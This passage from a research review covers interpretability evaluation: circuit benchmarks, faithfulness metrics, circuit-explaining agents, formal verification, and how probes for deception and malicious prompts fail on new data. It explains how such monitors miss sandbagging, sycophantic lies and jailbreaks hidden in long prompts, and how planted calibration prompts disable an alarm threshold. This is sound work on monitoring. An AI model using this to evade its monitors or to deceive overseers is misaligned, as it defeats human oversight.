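The first term penalises wrong answers. The second penalises any difference between the two networks' outputs when the researchers replace a component's activation with its value on another input and do the same to its partner in the compiled network. The third penalises any departure from the correct answer when they replace the activation of an unpaired component. The weight w was between 0.4 and 10 for the 16 main networks, and training continued until every such replacement gave the expected answer on validation data.

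The third term is the main innovation. Without it, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output. Networks trained with the term kept their intended circuits and had weight distributions close to those of ordinarily trained networks.

The circuits are still "known" only relative to the interventions used in training. Under zero ablation, some components outside the circuit affected the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

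### Precision and recall of recovered edges

With a known circuit, researchers can count a method's errors directly. Precision is the share of returned edges that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of true edges that the method returns. Leaving out its two idle layers, the compiled "x" counter has four nodes and six possible edges. Suppose a method returns three of them:

| Edge | In the circuit under resampling ablation | In the circuit under zero ablation | Returned |
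|---|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP block | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MLP block to head | Yes | Yes | No |
| Head to output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Input to head | No | Yes | Yes |
| Input to output | No | No | No |
| MLP block to output | No | No | No |

Measured against the resampling circuit, precision and recall are both 2/3. Measured against the zero-ablation circuit, precision is 3/3 and recall is 3/4.

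The two reference circuits differ in the edge from the input to the head. The model uses this edge only for the position of each token, which is the same for every input, so resampling preserves the information and zero ablation destroys it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, use this example to explain why three discovery methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit in an earlier study. The methods relied on resampling, but the study graded them against the zero-ablation circuit. After Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit and made all three methods score edges, each method recovered the circuits of two Tracr networks perfectly.

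Precision and recall depend on how many edges a method returns, so Gupta and colleagues use a measure that covers all cutoffs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. On the 16 main networks, ACDC did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over components. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while simple edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly.

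Most errors on these networks are missed edges, which made up between 72% and 81% of the errors for each of the three methods tested in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026). EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 true edges per network and added 0.54 false ones.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness score of the IOI circuit also depends on the ablation method. They list six choices that define a faithfulness test: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore the original signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Each of the seven published studies they compared used a different combination.

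Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they ablated edges instead of nodes, and generally lower scores when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated edges at the token positions named in the circuit, which they consider the closest match to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis.

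Even the order of averaging affects the faithfulness score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives a faithfulness of 2.5/2.5 = 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. The second procedure also gave much higher scores on the IOI data.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that works out that the next word should be a name and also chooses the right name. With mean ablation over similar sentences, the circuit only has to choose the right name, once the context has established that a name comes next. Neither ablation is wrong, but a faithfulness score from one can't support a claim about the circuit that the other tests for.

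Later studies have begun to vary the replacement value. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tests fixed sets of heads by removing them and by patching in both directions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares four replacement values when searching for the backup heads of the IOI circuit. Across these values, ranking heads by ablating one at a time scored 0.60 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a ranking that accounts for other ablations scored 0.94 to 0.97. Sensitivity to the replacement value therefore depends partly on the ranking method.

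A faithfulness test can also be much harder to pass when it uses a stricter replacement for the activations outside the circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits passed mean ablation far more easily than a test that replaced those activations with samples from the training distribution.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Miller and colleagues showed that a circuit's score can change. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes make researchers choose the wrong circuit. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in normally trained models: IOI, choosing a later year (Greater-Than), completing Python documentation (Docstring) and predicting the letters of an acronym.

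They compared only circuits of equal size and scored each one twice. Validation faithfulness, F, is the negative of the average KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the circuit's, so higher is better. Held-out agreement, Q, is the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model, including the model's mistakes. For Greater-Than, Q instead counts how often the predicted year is later than the starting year. A pair of circuits B and W is misranked when

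Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

In this case B does better on the new prompts, but a researcher who relied on faithfulness would choose W.

In the first experiment, which used no discovery method, Geng and colleagues took the published or built-in circuit for each task and swapped some of its components for the same number from outside it. They replaced between one component and 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions of each change where possible. When they compared the edited Greater-Than circuits with one another, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs under resampling, 6.2% under mean ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. The pairs misranked under zero ablation differed in Q by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

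Zero ablation sometimes ranks circuits more reliably than mean ablation. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions, the misranking rate was 3.9% under zero ablation and 33.9% under mean ablation.

They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits found by the same method. Edge-SP is a version of subnetwork probing that trains a mask over edges. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs.

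| Method | Trained models, resampling | Trained models, mean | Trained models, zero | InterpBench, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 7.2 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 2.5 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 8.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 16.2 |

Under resampling, the worse circuit had higher faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs from the trained models. Replacing KL divergence with a logit difference or a probability difference hardly changed the overall rate.

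Most of these resampling errors are small. The average gap in Q ranged from 0.9 to 2.0 points across the four methods. Each test set had only 100 prompts, and Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap, so some misrankings may depend on which prompts were in the validation and test sets. The large gaps under zero ablation are much harder to attribute to sampling. Some resampling errors are also serious. In the editing experiment on trained models, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs had a gap of at least five points.

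### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components compute something different than in the intact model.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. A main component outputs max(0, s + u − 2), where s is the task signal and u comes from another part of the network. A backup component outputs 0.5s. On one prompt, s = 1 and u = 2, so the main component contributes 1 and the backup 0.5, for a full output of 1.5. Circuit B keeps the main component and circuit W keeps the backup. Neither circuit includes the source of u, and ablation reduces the omitted component's output to zero.

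| Value supplied for u | Output of B | Output of W |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as in the intact model | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1, from another prompt | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, from zero ablation | 0 | 0.5 |

B contains the component that contributes most to the output, but when u is too low, that component fails and W comes closer than B to the full output. The second row shows that an activation from a real prompt can cause the same problem as an artificial zero.

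To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both validation and held-out prompts and whose Q differed by at least 0.5 points. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the signals outside them to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random sets of connections, grouped by the component that receives them. They counted a repair only if the same set corrected the ranking on both groups of prompts.

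This reversed the misranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically the excluded inputs of a single component.

The result is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to misranking, especially where a small restoration was enough. But the search had many chances to succeed, and a restored signal may supply information that the circuit could not compute on its own. It would help to know how often the same search can overturn a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues present restoration as a diagnosis, not as a new score.

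### A held-out test that is also an intervention

A circuit cannot run without some value for everything outside it, so Q does not show how the circuit behaves in the intact model. Geng and colleagues always use resampling to calculate Q, so the "better" circuit is the one that does better under resampling. Misranking rates are higher for mean and zero ablation partly because the faithfulness score then uses a different intervention from Q. A held-out test based on mean ablation could order some pairs differently.

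The InterpBench results also show that a higher Q does not always mean a more accurate mechanism. EAP-IG circuits had a higher average Q than the built-in circuit on nine of the ten networks and tied with it on the other. On one network, the built-in circuit agreed with the model on 97.8% of answers and the EAP-IG circuits on 100%. The EAP-IG circuits may contain all the essential edges and some useful extras, because the executable version of a built-in circuit has many more edges than its program requires. For one network, Geng and colleagues had to expand 30 listed edges to 587 to reproduce the circuit's behaviour in their edge-level test.

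Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering the mechanism. They show that faithfulness can conflict with a second behavioural test. To establish that faithfulness picks the wrong mechanism, one would have to compare the circuits' edges with the known ones, for example by measuring precision and recall.

### Testing agents that explain circuits

A correct set of components still needs an explanation of what each one does. Researchers have started using language model agents, which can run their own patching experiments, to write these explanations. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 annotated components. The researchers traced each component back to its source program,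 labelled it with one of five roles and wrote a short description of its function. In the "x" counter, they labelled the MLP block an "indicator" and the head an "aggregator".

The agent receives the circuit and some input–output examples, but no description of the task. In Khan and colleagues' system, HyVE, the agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal with an intervention. If the test fails, it can try again up to twice. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade the descriptions. Both also serve as agents in the comparison, so Khan and colleagues count only the lower grade, which limits the effect of any bias a model has towards its own work. Three human raters judged the descriptions of a separate circuit, made up of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers.

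| Model behind the agent | Correct role label | Description score (0–1) | Task identified | Correct descriptions on the Llama circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | Not tested |

The role labels are fairly easy, since an agent that always answered "mapper" would get 44% right. The descriptions are harder. On the Llama circuit, Gemini often treated signals that only correlated with the answer as causes of it.

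An agent can also give a good final answer without testing its explanation. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, the same materials without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, but ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

Khan and colleagues left out IOI because an agent may have already memorised the answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using an agent they built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. The agent seemed competitive with human researchers when they compared its explanations with those published for six circuits. But when they asked Claude about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles without running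 any experiments.

Memorisation was hard to spot in the agent's normal output because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, usually avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes. To measure how much it relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. The agent therefore used the experiments, but its steady accuracy below that level could come from memory or from real patterns that were still detectable despite the scrambling.

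Published explanations are also an imperfect standard for grading answers. One head in Pythia-160M was labelled a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary passages it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the label would be scored lower for a reasonable answer.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that does not require a published grouping of the heads to compare against. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's output changes. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small, so heads that an agent places in the same group should be more interchangeable than heads in different groups. In four of five tasks, groupings that scored better on this measure tended to match the published ones more closely, but there was almost no relationship for IOI in Pythia. The measure checks only the grouping, so it would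 not detect an agent that grouped the heads correctly but described every group wrongly.

### From built networks to trained ones

Gupta and colleagues argue that InterpBench is a worst-case test, because a method that can't recover the circuit of a tiny network that performs one task shouldn't be trusted on a large language model. This is reasonable, but a method may also fail because of how the networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every intervention succeeded. That could explain the poor results of EAP, which depends on a single gradient. If so, EAP might not do as badly on other networks.

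In Geng and colleagues' experiments under resampling, EAP-IG had the lowest misranking rate of the four methods on InterpBench and the highest on the trained models, while Edge-SP had the reverse pattern. Averaged over all four methods, the rate was 8.7% on InterpBench and 18.0% on the trained models. The tasks and the pools of circuits also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more realistic networks. It does show that an evaluation score can be more reliable for a method's circuits on one set of networks than on another.

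Gemini also wrote the highest-rated descriptions on AgenticInterpBench but did worst on the Llama circuit, though one circuit with ten components is weak evidence for ranking agents. Bayat Makou and colleagues also note concerns that results on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to naturally trained transformers.

More varied networks would help. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trains a model to locate circuits in networks it has not seen. InterpBench had too few distinct cases for this, so the study adds new ones and keeps related cases on the same side of the train-test split. This makes it a better test of generalisation across built networks, but it still provides little evidence about trained ones. Lindner and colleagues' own description of compiled models as a "minimum bar" seems right.

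### Guarantees over a declared set of inputs

All of these scores come from a finite sample of prompts and replacement activations. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to the model throughout a declared region of inputs. For a region of radius ε around an input x, the condition is

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

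where f_C is the circuit's output, f_G is the full network's, and δ is the largest difference allowed. Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verification program then either proves that no input in the region breaks the limit or fails to certify the circuit. The search starts from the whole network and removes a component only if the smaller circuit still passes.

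They compared this on small image classifiers with a search that checks only sampled inputs. The components are neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters for the other three datasets.

| Dataset | Sampled search: circuits that hold throughout the region | Sampled search: time | Verified search: time | Average circuit size, sampled and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 and 19.2 |
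| MNIST | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 612 s | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 991 s | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 and 6.8 |

All of the verified circuits hold throughout the region, because the search rejects any that don't. They are only slightly larger, but take thousands of times longer to find.

A second guarantee covers the choice of ablation. For a fixed input, it requires the circuit to stay within the limit for every replacement activation that a specified region of inputs could produce. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this condition. With this guarantee, researchers don't have to rely on a single replacement value, but they still have to choose the region.

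Hadad and colleagues also show why removing components one at a time may leave a circuit too large. Suppose three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with exclusive-or (XOR). The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the answer is x₂. Removing any one component changes the answer, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. They prove that this cannot happen if adding components never breaks a faithful circuit, and they give conditions on the input and replacement regions that guarantee that property.

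These proofs cover small changes to particular images, on networks far smaller than a modern language model. They don't show that the circuit works on a new kind of image, and a small change is harder to define for text.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) verifies a circuit at the scale of GPT-2 small by changing the model. It starts with a version whose attention and activation functions are easier to verify, removes the normalisation layers, and replaces selected attention heads with short symbolic programs. The resulting circuit has three edges and determines whether a quotation closes with a single or a double quote. A solver confirms that the circuit gives the right answer on all 1,280 declared prompts and that each edge is needed for at least some of them.

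Enumeration alone could check the answers on 1,280 prompts. The solver adds a guarantee about continuous changes to the residual stream. If m is the difference between the logits of the two quotes, and u₁ and u₂ are their output weights, the decision survives every change of up to ε in each entry when

m > ε‖u₁ − u₂‖₁

Somani verified this for ε = 0.01 on every prompt. The proof applies to the rebuilt model, so it does not show how the original model closes quotations. It also covers only the declared prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside them. Choosing the right closing bracket follows the same high-level rule with different symbols. But when Somani extracted a circuit for that task instead of constructing one, the circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads.

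## Testing probes on data unlike their training data

Hadad et al. and Somani could guarantee a circuit's behaviour only on a specified set of inputs. Probes have no such guarantee, yet researchers want to use them on unspecified inputs, for example to detect lies or malicious requests in live traffic.

### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe turns an activation vector h into a score s = w·h + b and a probability p = σ(s). The vector usually comes from a single layer, either at the last token or averaged over several tokens. If the label y is 1 for deceptive answers and 0 for honest ones, logistic regression picks the w and b that minimise

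−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term keeps the weights small. The language model itself does not change.

Researchers usually test a probe on a random fifth or so of their examples, which they hold out from training. These come from the same datasets as the training examples, so any cue that separates the classes in training also separates them in the test. If every malicious prompt comes from a collection of jailbreaks and every benign one from an archive of company emails, a probe can get a perfect score by recognising emails. High accuracy on a random split therefore shows that something in the activations distinguishes these datasets, but it is little evidence that the probe would work on others.

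### Leave-one-domain-out evaluation

A stricter design trains the probe on all domains but one and tests it on the one left out. For domains D₁ to D_K, the score for domain i is

G_i = M(f₋ᵢ, D_i)

where f₋ᵢ is the probe trained on every domain except D_i, and M is a measure such as accuracy. With four domains, researchers train four probes and get four scores. A common choice for M is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

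Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this design to probes for malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and treating each dataset as a domain. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, and leaving out whole datasets gave 0.912. Across four models the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six datasets had official test sets, which allow a comparison for each one:

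| Dataset | Accuracy when training included the dataset | Accuracy when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The probes could easily have used the source of a prompt as a cue, since a separate classifier identified the dataset from the same activations with 89.1% accuracy. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, performance on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, but it rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 points on another. This suggests that some of these directions carry information about both the dataset and malice. None of seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, improved the overall result by more than 0.7 points.

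The result also depends on what counts as a domain. If two datasets share a format or a method of construction, leaving out only one of them is a weak test. Some of the drop in both of Fomin's measures could also occur even if each probe ranked the prompts in its left-out dataset well. The accuracies use a fixed threshold, and the pooled AUC compares scores from many separately trained probes, which may not share a scale.

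### A good ranking with a bad threshold

To use a probe as an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the usual rule as

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of benign calibration prompts

where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. With 200 calibration prompts and α = 5%, the threshold sits just below the ten highest scores.

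AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change if every score rises by the same amount, but the number of scores above the threshold does. Suppose that benign and harmful scores each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. A shift then adds 1.3 to every score:

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
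| Mean benign score | 0 | 1.3 |
| Mean harmful score | 4 | 5.3 |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Benign prompts flagged | 1% | 15% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 95% | 99.9% |

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to give a 5% false alarm rate on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied those thresholds to prompts from real users. A linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8% of the benign prompts.

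Changing the model can have the same effect even if the prompts don't change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its 1% threshold fixed while replacing the language model with an updated version. In 10 of 18 tests the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

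The remedy is to reset the threshold using benign prompts that resemble the new traffic, which requires no examples of attacks. In the first nine of Shire and Kim's tests, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But the reference prompts must be trustworthy. With a 1% target and 1,000 stored prompts, the ten highest scores determine the threshold, so an attacker who plants ten high-scoring harmful prompts can raise it above the scores of almost all attacks. After the threshold was reset with planted prompts, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

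Recalibration also cannot improve the ranking. After Tehabsim and colleagues corrected the thresholds, some detectors still missed most attacks of a particular type. Their AUC was high anyway because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all benign traffic. Testers therefore need both AUC and the false-alarm rate to see what failed. The probe needs a new threshold if only the false-alarm rate gets worse, and new weights if AUC falls.

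### Deception probes

Deception is a demanding test of transfer because lies take many forms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using pairs of examples that contain the same factual statement. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one example and a deceptive person in the other. The researchers supplied the statements instead of letting the model write them, which makes the training data "off-policy". They dropped the last five tokens so that the probe could not simply detect whether the statement turns out to be true, and averaged the activations over the rest. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of answers that the model had written itself.

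The probe with the default prompts had a mean AUC of 0.689. Natarajan and colleagues looked for a better universal probe by trying many prompt pairs and keeping the one that did best on a small validation set. Its mean AUC was 0.721. They also wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset gave a mean AUC of 0.797.

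| Test dataset | AUC with default prompts | AUC of the best matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Sticking to a lie when questioned | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately underperforming | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Persuading someone of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |

The larger gain is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe by its score on the test data, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. But luck does not explain the whole gain. When they chose the probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On new datasets they generated for each type of deception, the probe designed for that type beat the default in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the top three in only eight. So knowing the type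 of deception in advance helps, but a probe's label is an unreliable guide to which probe will work best.

The choice of prompt pair mattered far more than anything else the researchers varied. Across 2,000 probes for Gemma, it explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each choice was varied, so a study with more similar prompts would find a smaller share for the prompt pair. Still, the results imply that a probe can work equally well across many topics and fail on a different kind of lie.

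*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested a lie-detection probe on new subjects but kept the same prompt formats. The probe, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained on lies about geography and separated lies from honest answers about science and history with an AUC of 1.000. All six combinations of training and test subject gave the same score. Every lie came from a prompt that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A probe that recognised only the fiction game would also score 1.000 on every subject. Nyoma acknowledges that the experiment cannot show transfer between formats.

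A later experiment in the same study changed the format from the fiction game to a bluffing game, in which the model tries to make the user believe something false. Average AUC fell to 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 between families. This is better evidence that something transfers, but both formats instruct the model to mislead, and a probe may be detecting that instruction. It may also rely on prompt length. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the deceptive ones, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 within the fiction-game format fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. Transfer between Qwen and a third model persisted, and the padding may have disturbed Phi-3 in some other way, so the cause of the drop is unresolved. A useful control would start the fiction game and then ask for a true answer.

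### Malicious-input probes

The evidence that probes rely on a surface cue is more direct for malicious prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one benign and one malicious dataset at a time. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On two unseen malicious datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, it ranged from 0% to 43.4% across seven models.

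These accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, but a shift in scores alone cannot explain the worst of them, because those probes also ranked prompts poorly. One probe for Gemma-3-27B caught none of the HarmBench prompts and wrongly flagged 10.2% of the benign prompts in Dolly. Lowering its threshold enough to catch some attacks would flag even more of the Dolly prompts.

To separate the form of a request from its meaning, Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests as harmful. After GPT-4o rephrased the requests with a different sentence structure, the probes flagged at most 17%. They also flagged 40–80% of another set of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple word-counting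 classifier was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original datasets, which shows that the original test was easy but not that the probes used the same words.

When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the same kinds of models were right at least 96.5% of the time, so the probe's failure doesn't mean that the models cannot recognise harm. If each class comes from a single dataset, any difference in style between the datasets predicts the label perfectly, and training does not favour a probe that detects meaning over one that detects style.

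More varied training data helps, but more on some datasets than others. For Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' probes detected 15–42% of AdvBench examples and 8–29% of HarmBench examples. Fomin's probes, trained on all the other datasets, detected 90.8% of AdvBench examples and 42.8% of HarmBench examples. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different classifiers and thresholds.

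Another remedy is to change which activation the probe reads. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, and used the activation at the end of that instruction. In tests that left out one dataset at a time, this raised average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where the probe was already close to its ceiling. Asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", with no meaning attached to either letter, gave a statistically equivalent gain on Llama and Gemma. The format of the instruction therefore seems to matter more than its content, and David and Fomin do not claim that the probe reads harmfulness.

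### Long prompts in Gemini

Failed transfer can also come from the way a probe combines tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and tested them on long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. A linear probe that averages over n tokens has the score

s = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

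where xⱼ is the activation at token j. Suppose that 20 harmful tokens score 9 each and all others score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 1, which is above a threshold of 0. If someone hides the same 20 tokens in 100,000 tokens of code, the average is about −1.

Kramár and colleagues tried replacing the average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions. Another design computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so adding harmless text cannot lower the score.

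| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | New jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| MultiMax, 20 directions | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
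| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The window design performs nearly as well as training on long prompts, which required 22 times the resources. But taking a maximum over a million tokens gives a probe many chances to raise a false alarm, and one version of MultiMax had a false alarm rate of 82.1%. Fixing the shift to long prompts also did not fix the other shifts, since the window probe still missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over two fifths of the new jailbreaks.

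As a further remedy, Kramár and colleagues send a prompt to a language model only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. When they passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars are wide.

### A surface cue or several representations

Researchers often explain a probe's failure to transfer in one of two ways. The probe may have learned a surface cue that accompanied the label in training, in which case better-controlled data would help. Or the model may represent the concept in several ways, and the probe may have learned only one. Training on examples of every kind, or using several probes, would then help.

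Before choosing between these explanations, it is worth checking whether a different probe on the same model would transfer. *Geometry* can differ from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple true and false statements had an AUC near 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10. An AUC of 0 means that the probe scored every true statement below every false one. This may be because these layers had not yet combined "not" with the rest of the sentence. Probes in the middle layers transferred well.

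Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar problem within one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on role-playing lies and tested them on deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging") and two datasets about concealing insider trading. They took the 100 largest principal components of the training activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. A greedy search then repeatedly added the component that most improved AUC on labelled examples from the test domain, but the probe's weights were trained only on the role-playing data. With 8 to 15 components, the probe nearly matched one trained on the test domain.

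| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing data, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing data, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing data, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test domain, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search needs labels from the new domain, so it is not a practical remedy. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each component from its most extreme examples and rate how well it should generalise. When they kept only the 19 top-rated components, they closed 78% of the gap on insider trading reports ((0.881 − 0.706)/(0.929 − 0.706)) and 25% on sandbagging. The training activations therefore contained a direction that transfers, but the ordinary probe mixed it with others that do not. They studied only one model and one training set, and did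 not test whether the model uses these components.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence for several representations of truth. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or fictional truth, transferred well to the other four. But these probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all domains together did well on all of them.

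Joint training alone does not prove that the domains share a representation. A single weight vector can add up several unrelated directions, each useful in one domain. Ying and colleagues therefore removed directions one at a time. After finding a unit direction v, they replaced each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

and trained a new probe on what remained. They first removed directions that worked across all domains, then ones shared by some domains, and finally trained probes on single domains. These last probes were still accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others. The activations therefore contain both general and specific information about truth.

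Even so, a direction that works on only one dataset could be a cue peculiar to that dataset. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary the cue and the concept independently, and then change the direction inside the model:

| Experiment | If the probe learned a surface cue | If the concept has several representations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cue and remove the concept | The probe still fires | The probe stops firing |
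| Make the cue equally common in both classes and retrain | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy stays high within the domain, and transfer still fails |
| Change the activation along the probe's direction | The behaviour need not change | The behaviour changes, mainly in that domain |

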